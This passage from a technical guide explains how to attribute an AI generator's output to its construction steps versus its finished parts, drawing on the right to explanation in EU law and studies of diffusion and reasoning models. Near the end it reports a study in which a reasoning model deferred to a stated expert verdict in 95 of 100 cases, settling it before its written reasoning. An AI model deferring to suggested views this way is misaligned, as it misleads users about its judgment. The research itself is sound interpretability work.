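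The court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that people can express their view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, the court thought it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

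In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the company had told the customer that it gave "equal weighting" to certain data about her, and the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the company's actual profiling led to the opposite result. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that, if so, the company had to explain how it had obtained the actual result. The ruling bears directly on the choice of target because it rejects an account of a procedure other than the one that produced the decision. It does not assess the Shapley value, since the weights in question applied to facts about a person, not to construction orders.

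The words "actually applied" therefore favour explaining the process when a decision comes from a stepwise generator. An analysis of the finished refusal letter could show which sentence makes it a refusal, or which stated ground sounds decisive, but the applicant might then object to a ground that had no influence on the decision. Chen and colleagues likewise recommended explaining the bank's particular model to refused loan applicants.

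This does not mean that anyone owes the applicant a table of process credits. The court ruled on a credit score, not a text generator, and its objection to describing every step would also apply to such a table. The explanation it suggested also involves varying the person's data, whereas step credit concerns parts of the output. If two generators have the same output distribution for every possible application, changing the applicant's income has the same effect on both distributions, whatever order the generators construct the output in. An auditor can measure that effect without step credit by changing the application and rerunning the system. Process credit helps with the rest of the explanation, for instance in establishing whether a refusal was already almost certain before the system produced the grounds in the letter.

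The right is also limited because the GDPR rule covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains, the rule does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee merely rubber-stamps it. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes an earlier ruling that extends the rule to a score if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The rule could plausibly cover a generator's output on the same basis, though neither ruling concerned a generator.

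The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says this right covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) infers that the system's role would "presumably" include why it produced an output with an undesirable characteristic for the person affected. This reading leaves open whether an explanation has to mention construction steps.

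### Questions that need both targets

Many requests cover both the object and the process. After an incident, a client typically asks what went wrong and how to keep it from happening again. In the A-and-B example, the auditor would report that the combination triggers the flag, that removing either part clears this object, and that future runs should be checked when A is added. The first two findings concern the object and the third concerns the process. Averaging the two credits for A, 0.50 and 0.72, would give 0.61, which is not the right credit for either question.

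Editing also becomes a mixed question if the model, rather than a chemist, makes the repair, because the auditor needs the object to find out which edits would work and the process to find out which of them the model would reverse. If the A-first generator undoes its last step and chooses again, it will put B back in 90 per cent of cases, and the flag will return. If it undoes both steps, the chance of a flag falls to 18 per cent. Removing B is therefore a good edit of the object, but it leaves a poor point from which to restart this generator. In the B-first generator, undoing the last step removes A instead and leaves the same 90 per cent chance of a flag.

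### Writing the target down

An auditor who has chosen a target should record it in enough detail for someone else to see what the numbers mean. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes a format for feature attribution, the practice of scoring each part of a model's input by how much it contributes to an output. Such scores are ambiguous for language models because each generated token is an output and then becomes an input for the next. A contract in this sense is a statement of five things, whose initials spell SCOPE if "conditioning" stands for what the analyst holds fixed. They fit step credit with little adjustment:

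| Element | Process credit in the A-first run | Object credit |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Expected score V, as a probability | As-is score |
| Conditioning | Steps already taken at each point | The checker and the treatment of missing parts |
| Output explained | The flag on this object | The flag on this object |
| Process | This model, settling A and then B | Not used |
| Eligible features | The two construction steps | The parts A and B |

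The five elements have no separate place for order weights, so the auditor should add those as a sixth entry.

Nguyen illustrates the ambiguity with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the preceding text is eligible for credit, much of the credit for "noir" goes to the French words before it, because they help predict what comes next. If only the prompt is eligible, most of the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word accounts for "noir".

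To measure how much this matters, Nguyen had a language model answer 120 short factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the tokens the model had already generated received 29 per cent of it, the question received 25 per cent, and the rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. Reading these scores as an account of the prompt's influence is an error that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Holding the generated tokens fixed and excluding them from credit also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order, and on average 56 per cent of the top five tokens stayed in the top five.

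The exact percentages deserve some caution because they come from one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, applied to short answers from one model. The method's scores should add up to the change in the model's output, but on this model their sum was often far too low or too high. In a test on 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy was 47 per cent of the change even at the finest setting. This was mainly because the model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the method kept recomputing which ones. Holding that selection fixed reduced the discrepancy to 17 per cent. The rankings were still informative, since for 91 per cent of the targets, removing the top-ranked tokens affected the output more than removing random ones.

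A problem similar to the one with recomputed selections arises in masked diffusion models that choose their order during generation. When an auditor samples completions from a partial object, the model can repeat the original run's order or choose again. For process credit it has to choose again, because V averages over what this model would do. The conditioning entry should record which option the auditor used.

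The score entry also affects how much credit each step gets. Nguyen found a rank correlation of only 0.47 between attributions of a token's probability and attributions of its log probability, although both describe the same prediction. In the A-and-B example, A's process credit is about 7 times B's when the auditor measures V as a probability. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 15 times B's, because A's credit is ln(0.90 / 0.18) = 1.61 and B's is ln(1 / 0.90) = 0.11.

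Nguyen also describes a mixed question that developers often meet. A model summarises a document and includes an invented fact, and the attribution scores fall mostly on the summary's own earlier words. These scores explain how the model predicted the next word and support a repair to the way it generates text, but they don't show that the document played no part. To find out whether a passage in the document led the model to invent the fact, the developer has to hold the earlier words fixed and make only the document eligible for credit. The two contracts can lead to different repairs, and the developer may need both.

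Nguyen acknowledges that the framework does not determine which contract to use, since the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. The auditor has to supply the audit question and the test, and should complete the contract before computing any credit. Otherwise, a developer who wants to keep part B could look at both sets of results and report the 0.10.

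## Establishing the order the model actually used

Process credit is only as accurate as the record of the order it starts from. Suppose the B-first generator produces a flagged object, and the auditor assumes the generator settled A first because A comes first in the file. The report will give A 0.72 and B 0.10, the reverse of the truth. The shares still add up to 0.82, so neither the total nor the finished object will reveal the mistake. The auditor needs a record that the generator made while it was running.

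### What to log

For each run, the generator should save:

- every partial object, because the rollouts that estimate V have to start from exactly these objects
- the position chosen at each step, meaning which part the model settled
- the value chosen for that position, such as a token or the decision to include a fragment
- the random seed, along with the model version and hardware, so that someone else can repeat the run
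- the decoding rule, including the temperature, the output length and any limit on which positions the model may fill

The log needs separate entries for position and value because some models choose them separately. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) notes that masked diffusion models do this, and the GFlowNet that Gritsaev and colleagues trained does too. Either choice can earn credit. In the model with three opening moves, the flag is certain once the model selects A's position first. If the model chooses position and value separately, the choice of position earns the whole 0.82 and the decision to include A earns nothing. A single log entry for "A included" would not show which choice earned the credit.

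The decoding rule needs its own entry because the auditor can't always infer it from the steps. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) tested a masked diffusion model under three rules, asking it for bare answers to 250 arithmetic questions. One rule left an average of 256.5 positions open at each step and another left 15.8, yet the model fixed the same tokens at the same steps because the answers were too short for the limits on open positions to matter. On longer responses, the same rules led to different orders and different answers, so an auditor who sampled rollouts under the wrong rule would estimate the wrong V.

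Temperature matters even more, because at temperature zero the model always takes its most probable choice, so each partial object has only one completion. V then equals f(x) from the start, and every step gets zero credit. Yeom and colleagues ran their main experiments at this setting, so their logs establish an order but would yield no process credit.

The auditor also has to check the logging code. Yeom and colleagues compared theirs with the unmodified generator and used 40 questions to check that later changes to the code had not altered the output tokens, the steps at which the model fixed them, or the number fixed per step. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) also tested whether the model's predictions lined up with the right positions. A shift of one position would assign each token's numbers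 to its neighbour.

### When the design fixes the order

For a left-to-right language model or a GFlowNet with a prescribed order, a short test run is enough to confirm the order.

Some designs fix only part of the order. One of the rules that Yeom and colleagues tested completes blocks of 32 positions from left to right but lets the model choose the order within each block. The auditor can get the order of the blocks from the design but needs a log for the order within each block.

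### When the model chooses the order during the run

Some masked diffusion models can mask a token again after revealing it. Yeom and colleagues therefore say that a token commits at the first step after which it stays visible. The commitment order is the order in which tokens commit, and if the model can mask tokens again, the auditor can be sure of this order only once the run is over. The auditor should still compute V from the partial objects as they stood at the time, including any tokens the model later removed.

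Aswal and Hudelot define commitment differently, as the earliest step from which the probability of the model's final answer token stays above 0.5. This measures when the model became confident, which may not be when the token became final. An auditor who borrows commitment times from another study should check which definition that study used.

Yeom and colleagues call a response answer-first if the model commits the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. They gave LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model trained from scratch, 1,069 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. When the prompt asked only for a closing sentence with the answer, 15.9 per cent of responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step", which people use to get reasoning before an answer, raised the rate to 24.5 per cent.

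Accuracy also depended more on the order with the step-by-step prompt. The researchers compared letting the model fill any blank position with restricting it to the leftmost blank and the 15 positions after it. The restriction raised accuracy from 76.9 to 82.5 per cent with the plain prompt, and from 74.3 to 83.2 per cent with the step-by-step prompt.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 73.9 per cent of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first when the output had 512 positions. The answer typically committed 23 per cent of the way through the run, and the median reasoning token at 50 per cent. The share of reasoning that committed after the answer depended heavily on the model and on the output length:

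| Model | 256 positions | 512 positions | 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 80% | 77% | 2% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 84% | 80% | 6% |
| Dream-7B | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Dream-7B's developers adapted it to diffusion from a left-to-right model. This may explain why it usually reasons first, but the models also differ in architecture and training data. The two LLaDA rows show that an auditor who logs LLaDA-8B at 1,024 positions learns almost nothing about its order at 512.

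Whether end-of-text tokens are suppressed can matter as much. In one GSM8K test, 17 per cent of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first with the usual suppression, compared with 77 per cent without it. The second figure is based on only 22 responses, because nearly all the others contained only an answer.

These comparisons don't establish that an early answer causes errors, because hard questions might lead to both. Yeom and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with 640 multiple-choice questions. Each output had 280 blank positions for reasoning and one for the answer, a single letter. In one condition, the model could not fill the answer position until step 140, about halfway through. In the other, they held back a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at almost the same time as the answer. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying the reasoning token,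 by 2.5 percentage points for LLaDA-8B, 2.2 for LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 for Dream-7B.

Dream had more room to improve, since it scored only 55.3 per cent without any delay, against about 87 per cent for the others. Its larger gain therefore doesn't show that it is the model most prone to fixing its answers too early. Delaying the answer removed about 25 per cent of each LLaDA model's errors and 32 per cent of Dream's. The test also changed the timing it was meant to study, because Dream fixed its answer 0.7 per cent of the way through the run when a position was reserved for it, compared with 42 per cent in its ordinary MATH-500 responses. The result is good evidence that timing matters when the output has a reserved answer position, as a form or a fixed template might, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in free text. The answer may also simply be a more influential token than the one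 chosen for comparison.

### What late reasoning can have done

Reasoning that the model committed after its answer cannot have helped to produce that answer, even if the reasoning is sound and appears above the answer on the page. Suppose the score is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Once the model has committed the whole answer, V stays at 0 or 1, so every later step earns zero credit.

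The label "answer-first" is too coarse for this conclusion because it compares medians. Nearly half the reasoning tokens in such a response may have committed before the answer and could have influenced it. The auditor should check whether each reasoning token committed before the last answer token to commit. Even then, an earlier commit shows only that the token could have influenced the answer. The conclusion also depends on the score. If the client asks about the toxicity of the whole text, late reasoning can receive credit like any other part.

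Another limit is that the log records only tokens, not the computation inside the network. At each step, a masked diffusion model predicts all the blank positions together but keeps only some of the predictions. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) describes training a variant whose blank positions could not draw on one another's internal representations. Accuracy fell from 80.2 to 68.1 per cent on Sudoku and from 96.9 to 71.5 per cent on Zebra logic puzzles. The discarded predictions evidently help the model make the ones it keeps.

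When LLaDA-8B fixes an answer early, it may already have worked something out at the positions where its written reasoning will later appear. Yeom and colleagues likewise warn against treating an early answer as a guess, since the network processes the full question at every step. In the credit refusal, if the log shows that the model fixed the verdict before the reasons, an auditor can report that the printed reasons did not lead to the verdict, but not that the model had no reasons.

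Aswal and Hudelot divide a model's support for its own output among the words of the prompt, at a chosen step and layer of the network. They do this by following the gradient of that support as the prompt goes from masked to visible. They applied the method to a small diffusion model (355 million parameters) that had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The model was confident of its "yes" answers from the first step but only barely confident of its "no" answers. Despite this difference, the attributions for both kinds of answer centred on the same depth in the network.

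This method credits words in the prompt, not construction steps, so it can complement process credit but not replace it. The researchers regard its results as hypotheses to test by experiment. Nguyen describes an approach closer to step credit. The analyst disturbs one stage of the run and measures how much the probability of the final output changes. That could show, for example, at which stage a model settled on "Paris" as the capital of France. But this approach compares a stage with a damaged version of the same stage, whereas process credit compares a step with what the model would do on average.

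### Asking for an order and getting one

A client may hope to control the order through the prompt. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to print either the reasoning or the answer first. Their own benchmark has 1,000 problems that require the model to find numbers hidden in a passage and put them into a formula. On this benchmark, the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 91.8 to 29.4 per cent correct when it had to answer first, while LLaDA-8B fell only from 69.0 to 57.3 per cent. LLaDA-8B lost almost nothing on GSM8K. Dream-7B's losses were between those of the other two models.

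Yu and colleagues propose that LLaDA fills the positions it is most confident about first, so a hard answer stays blank while the model fills in easier text around it. When the answer was placed first in the output, the model completed it at step 10 of 256 on average for the simplest formula and at step 203 for the hardest. When the researchers forced the same model to fill positions from left to right, it always completed the answer between steps 10 and 14.

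This is convincing evidence that the model commits to harder answers later, but weaker evidence that waiting makes them correct. On the hardest formula, where the model waited longest, it got 1 of 109 problems right.

Both studies found that commitment order can depart from page order. One found LLaDA reasoning before it answers and the other found it answering before it reasons, partly because they varied different things. Yu and colleagues changed the order on the page, while Yeom and colleagues kept the page order and changed which positions the model was allowed to fill. An answer-first rate of 15.9 to 24.5 per cent on GSM8K is also consistent with the claim that LLaDA usually works out the reasoning first.

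The measurements also differ. Yu and colleagues count the steps from the start of the run until the answer commits, whereas the answer-first label depends on whether the answer commits before the reasoning. A harder problem can delay both but delay the reasoning more. Yeom and colleagues found that the answer-first rate rises with difficulty, from 36.4 per cent at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2 per cent at the hardest. An auditor who knew only that answers to hard problems commit late would expect the rate to fall.

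I don't think the two studies can be fully reconciled on output length. Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA gained less from waiting with 256 positions than with 64. They list two conditions under which its robustness breaks down, which are long outputs and problems whose answer is about as easy as the steps leading to it. But in the MATH-500 results above, longer outputs nearly eliminated the reasoning that came after the answer. The tasks are very different, since competition problems need much more room than a short formula, and neither study compared output lengths on both kinds of task. In any case, an auditor can't tell from stable accuracy under a changed prompt which order a particular run followed.

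### When the model fixes several parts at once

Yu and colleagues had LLaDA fill 256 positions in 256 steps, one token at a time. Operators often use fewer steps to save time, so the model has to fill several positions at once. It samples those tokens independently, as He and colleagues note, so it cannot base its choice of one on another.

Parts that a generator determines together have no order among themselves, even if the software writes one into memory before the other. The auditor should treat them as one construction step with one credit. Suppose a generator determines A and B together, including each independently with probability 0.20. It produces both with probability 0.04, so the joint step's credit is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The change in output probability from 0.18 is a separate problem.

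If the client insists on separate figures, the auditor can average over the possible orders within the step while keeping the order of the steps. With A known to be in and B still to come, the chance of a flag is 0.20, because the model drew B without seeing A. A therefore adds 0.16 if it goes first and 0.80 if it goes second, an average of 0.48, and B gets the same. The report should say that this split is a convention, since the model's process supports only the figure of 0.96 for the pair.

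### Orders that the model has learned

When a GFlowNet learns its own construction order, the auditor should look at the runs to see which order it learned, rather than assume it learned the one the designers hoped for. The checksum experiments of Gritsaev and colleagues show why. Their strings have 30 symbols, of which the first 7 are random and each of the other 23 usually equals the sum of two of the first 7, modulo 5. As described earlier, between one and ten of ten training runs converged, depending on the fixed order. When the orders were drawn at random and then kept fixed, two of ten runs converged.

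The model then learned an order, with a penalty that discouraged it from spreading probability over many orders. Four out of five runs converged. The models tended to fill in the first 7 symbols (the inputs) early. In the version that converged fastest, these symbols came at step 11.7 on average and the checksums at step 16.7. If all 7 had come first, the averages would have been 4 and 19. Without the penalty, the preference was clearer (7.7 and 17.9), but only one run in five converged. An auditor who wrote that the model builds the inputs before the checksums would be wrong about many individual steps.

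The orders also changed during training. The models searched for an order for roughly the first 40,000 iterations, then mostly kept it while they learned to predict the symbols. A log from an early version of a model may therefore be useless for establishing the order the deployed version uses.

On Sudoku, models with learned orders converged no faster than models with simple fixed ones. Taking the order from a conventional Sudoku solver did help. In one comparison, the network had 98.6 per cent of digits right at a point where filling the grid row by row gave 96.5 per cent. The learned-order model also improved, without retraining, when the researchers overrode its choice and had it fill the cell it predicted with the highest confidence. The order a model learned can therefore differ from the order an operator runs it in, and process credit concerns the order in which it was run.

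In another test, Gritsaev and colleagues inserted the correct digit at every step and compared the model's choice of cells with the solver's. This is a reasonable way to study the model's preferences, but the resulting trace doesn't give the order of any real run in which the model makes a mistake, so an auditor should not use it to assign process credit.

### Weighting the orders as the model does

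If the client asks how the model typically builds an object, the auditor can average the process credits over runs, giving each order the weight that the model gives it. Suppose the generator in the example chooses its order at random and settles A first in 75 per cent of runs. Then

A: 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.565

B: 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.255

The total is again 0.82. Equal weights would hide the model's preference.

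The weight of each order has to be its frequency among runs that end in the object being explained. The model with three opening moves settles B first in 82 per cent of all its runs, but in every run that produces both parts, it settles A first. For a flagged object, A first therefore has a weight of 1, and using the overall frequency would be badly misleading.

In a GFlowNet that has converged, the backward policy gives these weights directly. If the GFlowNet has not converged, the backward policy may not match the orders the model uses, so the auditor should count orders in actual runs. A masked diffusion model will hardly ever produce the same long text twice, so the auditor can either explain the single run or average over a class of outputs, such as all refusals, and state what the class is.

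The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of parts, but many orders are equivalent for a given part. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) groups orders that have the same set of parts before the part in question. For example, A comes last in both B–C–A and C–B–A and adds the same amount in each, so the two orders are equivalent for A, though not for B. Ten parts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but each part has only 512 groups, and the auditor needs just one contribution per group.

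Companeetz and colleagues give equal weight to every order that fits an assumed causal graph, so each group's weight is proportional to the number of orders in it. For process credit, a group's weight is instead the sum of the model's probabilities for those orders. If the generator uses B–C–A in 30 per cent of the relevant runs and C–B–A in 10 per cent, their group has a weight of 0.40 in A's credit.

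The grouping is valid only if V depends on which parts are in place and not on how they got there. This condition fails for a rule like the one in the delay experiment, which keeps a position closed until step 140. If the number of parts fixed per step varies, the same partial object can have a different V at step 100 than at step 150, and the auditor has to treat these as different states.

When there are still too many groups, Companeetz and colleagues sample orders at random, using a special procedure to draw the allowed orders with equal probability. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. An auditor of a stepwise generator can instead run the model and keep the runs that end in the relevant object, because these contain each order as often as the model uses it.

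## Computing credit for the model's process

With a log of every partial object in a run, the auditor can estimate process credit from rollouts.

### The rollout procedure

1. Cut the run after every construction step. This gives the partial objects s_0 (empty), s_1 and so on, up to s_T (the finished object).
2. From each partial object, sample N rollouts with the model and decoding rule of the original run. If the model chooses its own order, let it choose again in every rollout.
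3. Score each completed object with f and average the N scores to estimate V. The finished object needs no rollouts, because its V is simply f(x).
4. Subtract each estimate from the one after it. The differences are the credits c_1 to c_T.
5. Give each credit a standard error, which is the typical size of its sampling error.

When the score is 0 or 1, an estimate of V from N rollouts has variance V(1 − V)/N. A credit is the difference between two independent estimates, so the variances add:

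SE(c_t) = √[V(s_t)(1 − V(s_t))/N + V(s_(t−1))(1 − V(s_(t−1)))/N]

In the A-first generator, V is 0.18 at the start and 0.90 once A is in. With N = 50 rollouts, the standard error of A's credit is √(0.1476/50 + 0.09/50) = 0.07, so the auditor can report 0.72 with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.58 to 0.86. B's credit has a smaller standard error, 0.04, because one of the two values in the difference is exact. But B's credit is also small, so its interval, from about 0.02 to 0.18, barely excludes zero.

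The credits of two neighbouring steps depend on the same estimate, so an error in it raises one credit and lowers the other by the same amount. If the rollouts after A give 0.94 instead of 0.90, A gets 0.04 too much and B gets 0.04 too little, while the total stays the same. An auditor who sees a suspiciously high credit next to a suspiciously low one should first rerun the rollouts from the point between the two steps. It also helps to run extra rollouts from the empty object, since every run from the same prompt starts there and can reuse them. Even so, reducing the standard error of A's credit to 0.01 would take about 2,400 rollouts at each point.

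The credits of the possible choices at a step average to zero when weighted by the model's probabilities, as they did for the decision on A (+0.72 with probability 0.20, −0.18 with probability 0.80). The auditor can use this to test the code by drawing many next steps from one partial object, estimating the credit of each and averaging them. If the average is clearly different from zero, the rollouts before and after the cut usually ran under different settings. For example, the software may have restarted a step counter that the decoding rule depends on.

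The zero average applies to everything the model might have done from that point, but not to runs that an auditor picks because they ended badly. In the example, the credits in every flagged run total 0.82, so an auditor learns nothing new from finding a positive total in such a run.

### Finding the steps that moved the outcome

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to chains of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. It defines the importance of a reasoning step as its advantage, which is the same quantity as process credit.

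Two scores can measure a step's credit. The first is 1 if the final answer is correct. The second is 1 if the final answer matches the one the model gave in the original run, right or wrong. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer needs the second score. If a step moves the model from one wrong answer to another, its credit is large under the second score and zero under the first.

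The researchers took 180 mathematics problems, from grade-school arithmetic to competition questions, and collected ten responses to each from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also ran the smallest model on three of the six problem sets in its "thinking" mode, which produces much longer reasoning. They split the responses into steps at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts at each step.

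With so many steps, testing each credit separately produces false positives. In a run of 300 steps whose true credits are all zero, about 15 would still pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. Small changes are also hard to detect. When V is near 0.5 and N is 50, a credit has a standard error of 0.10, and Du and colleagues calculate that a single comparison with 50 rollouts on each side can reliably detect only a change of about 0.28. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step.

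They solve this with changepoint detection, assuming that V stays level for a stretch, jumps, and stays level again. An algorithm divides the run into such stretches, adding a boundary only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. All the rollouts within a stretch then count towards one estimate of V, so the estimate for a 25-step stretch uses 1,250 rollouts. The researchers call a step consequential if the data locate the jump at that single step and give at least a 95 per cent probability that V changed there by more than 0.1. When the score measured agreement with the model's own answer, the algorithm found 17,310 boundaries, of which 7,563 met both conditions.

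As a check, they selected steps using a random half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half. Between 97 and 99 per cent of consequential steps passed again, compared with 10 to 36 per cent of the steps selected with separate tests. Part of that gap arises because separate tests with only 25 rollouts would often miss a real effect the second time. But the direction of the change matched between the two halves for only 51 to 69 per cent of the steps selected with separate tests, so many of them must have been noise.

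Pooling can be misleading when V changes gradually. In simulations where V climbed steadily over five steps, the method identified a single consequential step in 81 per cent of runs, and 4 to 13 per cent of the real runs showed signs of such climbs. The method also never counts a jump that the next step reverses. An auditor who uses changepoints should therefore plot the raw estimates too and check that any identified step coincides with a jump.

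In one response to a geometry problem, two steps raise a possible error. The first is about the problem's setup, and the chance of the response's final answer doesn't change there. The second, 85 steps later, is about the coordinates of point A, which did contain a sign error. At that step, the chance of the final answer, which is correct, rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. With 50 rollouts, that increase is more than five standard errors.

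Du and colleagues think a reader can't tell from the text alone which of the two sentences matters more. The second names a specific point, which might alert a careful reader, but their larger test supports the general claim. They gave language models the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked how much the step had changed the chance of the final answer. The best of these judges scored only a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allows. Models that the researchers trained for the task did better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were consequential, close to the limit set by noise. When the answer was right, only 8 to 16 per cent were, against a limit of 72 per cent.

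Some of the success on wrong answers may be easy to achieve, since a consequential step there is often just the one that states the answer. The judges also had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones did better. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached at most 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Small classifiers that read the reasoning model's internal activations reached at least 80 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with process credit, because Nikankin and colleagues count a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. Their labels also came from a method that uses the model's internals, which may favour the classifiers, although they ran a control with other labels. Still, both studies give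 an auditor good reason not to estimate credit by reading the transcript.

Sometimes no step in a run earns much credit, and that can be informative. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, in thinking mode, 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had clearly judged every poster to be in the wrong. With a plain question, 58 per cent of responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, only 15 per cent did, and the model gave the expert's verdict in 95 of the 100 cases. In most of these responses, the verdict was predictable before the reasoning began. As with the credit refusal, that doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

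### What produced the result and what it depended on

A client who asks which step was responsible may want to know which step helped to bring about the result, or which step the result would not have happened without. The philosopher Ned Hall argued in "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004) that these are different relations, which he called production and dependence.

Suppose a new checker flags an object if it has A or B. A generator first adds A half the time, and then always adds B. In one run it adds both. A came first and was enough for the checker to flag the object, but the checker would have flagged it without A, because the generator always adds B.

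Process credit doesn't show A's role here. The flag is certain from the beginning, so V is 1 throughout and both steps earn 0. To find the step that triggered the flag, the auditor can score each saved partial object as it stands, if the checker accepts unfinished objects. This score rises from 0 to 1 when A is added and stays at 1 when B is added. If the generator settled B first, the score would rise at B instead, which is correct because B would then have triggered the flag.

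The as-is score along a run identifies the step that completed the flag but can miss steps that prepared it. With the original checker, which requires both parts, the score changes only when the second part arrives, although the first contributed just as much.

Dependence needs a comparison with the alternatives. Du and colleagues define it as the expected score after the step minus the average expected score if the model had done something else. They prove that it equals the process credit divided by the probability of doing something else:

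dependence = c_t / (1 − π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes step a from partial object s. For the proof, let V(s, a) be the expected score after that step. V(s) is a weighted average of V(s, a) and the expected score under the alternatives, with weights π(a | s) and 1 − π(a | s). Subtracting V(s) from V(s, a) therefore leaves 1 − π(a | s) times the difference between V(s, a) and the expected score under the alternatives.

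| Checker and step | Probability of the step | Process credit | Change in as-is score | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both parts: A, settled first | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Needs both parts: B, settled second | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Needs either part: A, settled first | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs either part: B, settled second | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | not defined |

With the original checker, B has a seventh of A's process credit but slightly higher dependence. The object needed both parts to be flagged, and A's dependence is below 1 only because the model might still have left B out. In the last row, the formula divides zero by zero because this generator never leaves B out. The auditor can still remove B by hand and see that the flag remains, but this model would not have made the resulting object.

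The formula is hard to apply to text because a model rarely writes exactly the same sentence twice. The probability of any given sentence is therefore close to zero, and dependence comes out almost equal to process credit. That result is misleading if nearly every alternative is a paraphrase, because the formula then compares the step with itself in other words. The auditor needs a rule for when two sentences make the same point. Du and colleagues leave this problem open and do not test the dependence measure on real responses.

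### Replacing a sentence with a different one

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had already proposed such a rule. For each sentence S in a chain of thought, they sample 100 rollouts that keep S and 100 that start just before it. From the second group they keep only the rollouts whose replacement sentence T differs in meaning from S. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below the median for the dataset. The importance of S is then

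importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the first distribution and q the second. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree.

This measure handles any number of possible answers, but Du and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards or away from the answer in question, and that it can grow because probability shifted between two irrelevant answers. It can also become infinite. In the A-first generator with the original checker, leaving out A rules out a flag, while including A leaves a 10 per cent chance of no flag, so A's importance is ln(1/0.10) = 2.30. B's importance is infinite because including B makes "no flag" impossible.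 The comparison for B also rests on very little data, because only about ten of 100 rollouts from just before B leave it out. For a yes-or-no property, a simple difference in probability is easier to estimate and to explain.

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, and the responses averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had higher importance than sentences that recalled facts or performed calculations.

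A method that takes less computing time gave a different ranking. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. The rankings differ because a forced answer measures what the model could say now, whereas V measures where it would end up. In one response, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It overlooked a leading zero and headed for 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell over several sentences. That chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The forced-answer method missed the effect of this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion. An auditor who uses forced answers to save computing time is therefore not estimating process credit.

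The study covers only 20 responses, all to problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. Bogdan and colleagues also measured importance from the model's attention patterns, which agreed only weakly with the resampling results, with correlations of about 0.2. They acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle results with several sufficient causes, as in the example where either A or B is enough.

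### When a removed idea comes back

A model can also undo the removal of a sentence by bringing its idea back later. If a rollout replaces a sentence about a deadline, the model may still mention the deadline three sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistently an idea returns. They resample from the sentence and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until no close match appears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience.

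They then change the importance formula so that it compares S only with rollouts in which nothing similar to S appears at any later point:

importance++(S) = D_KL[p(answer | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

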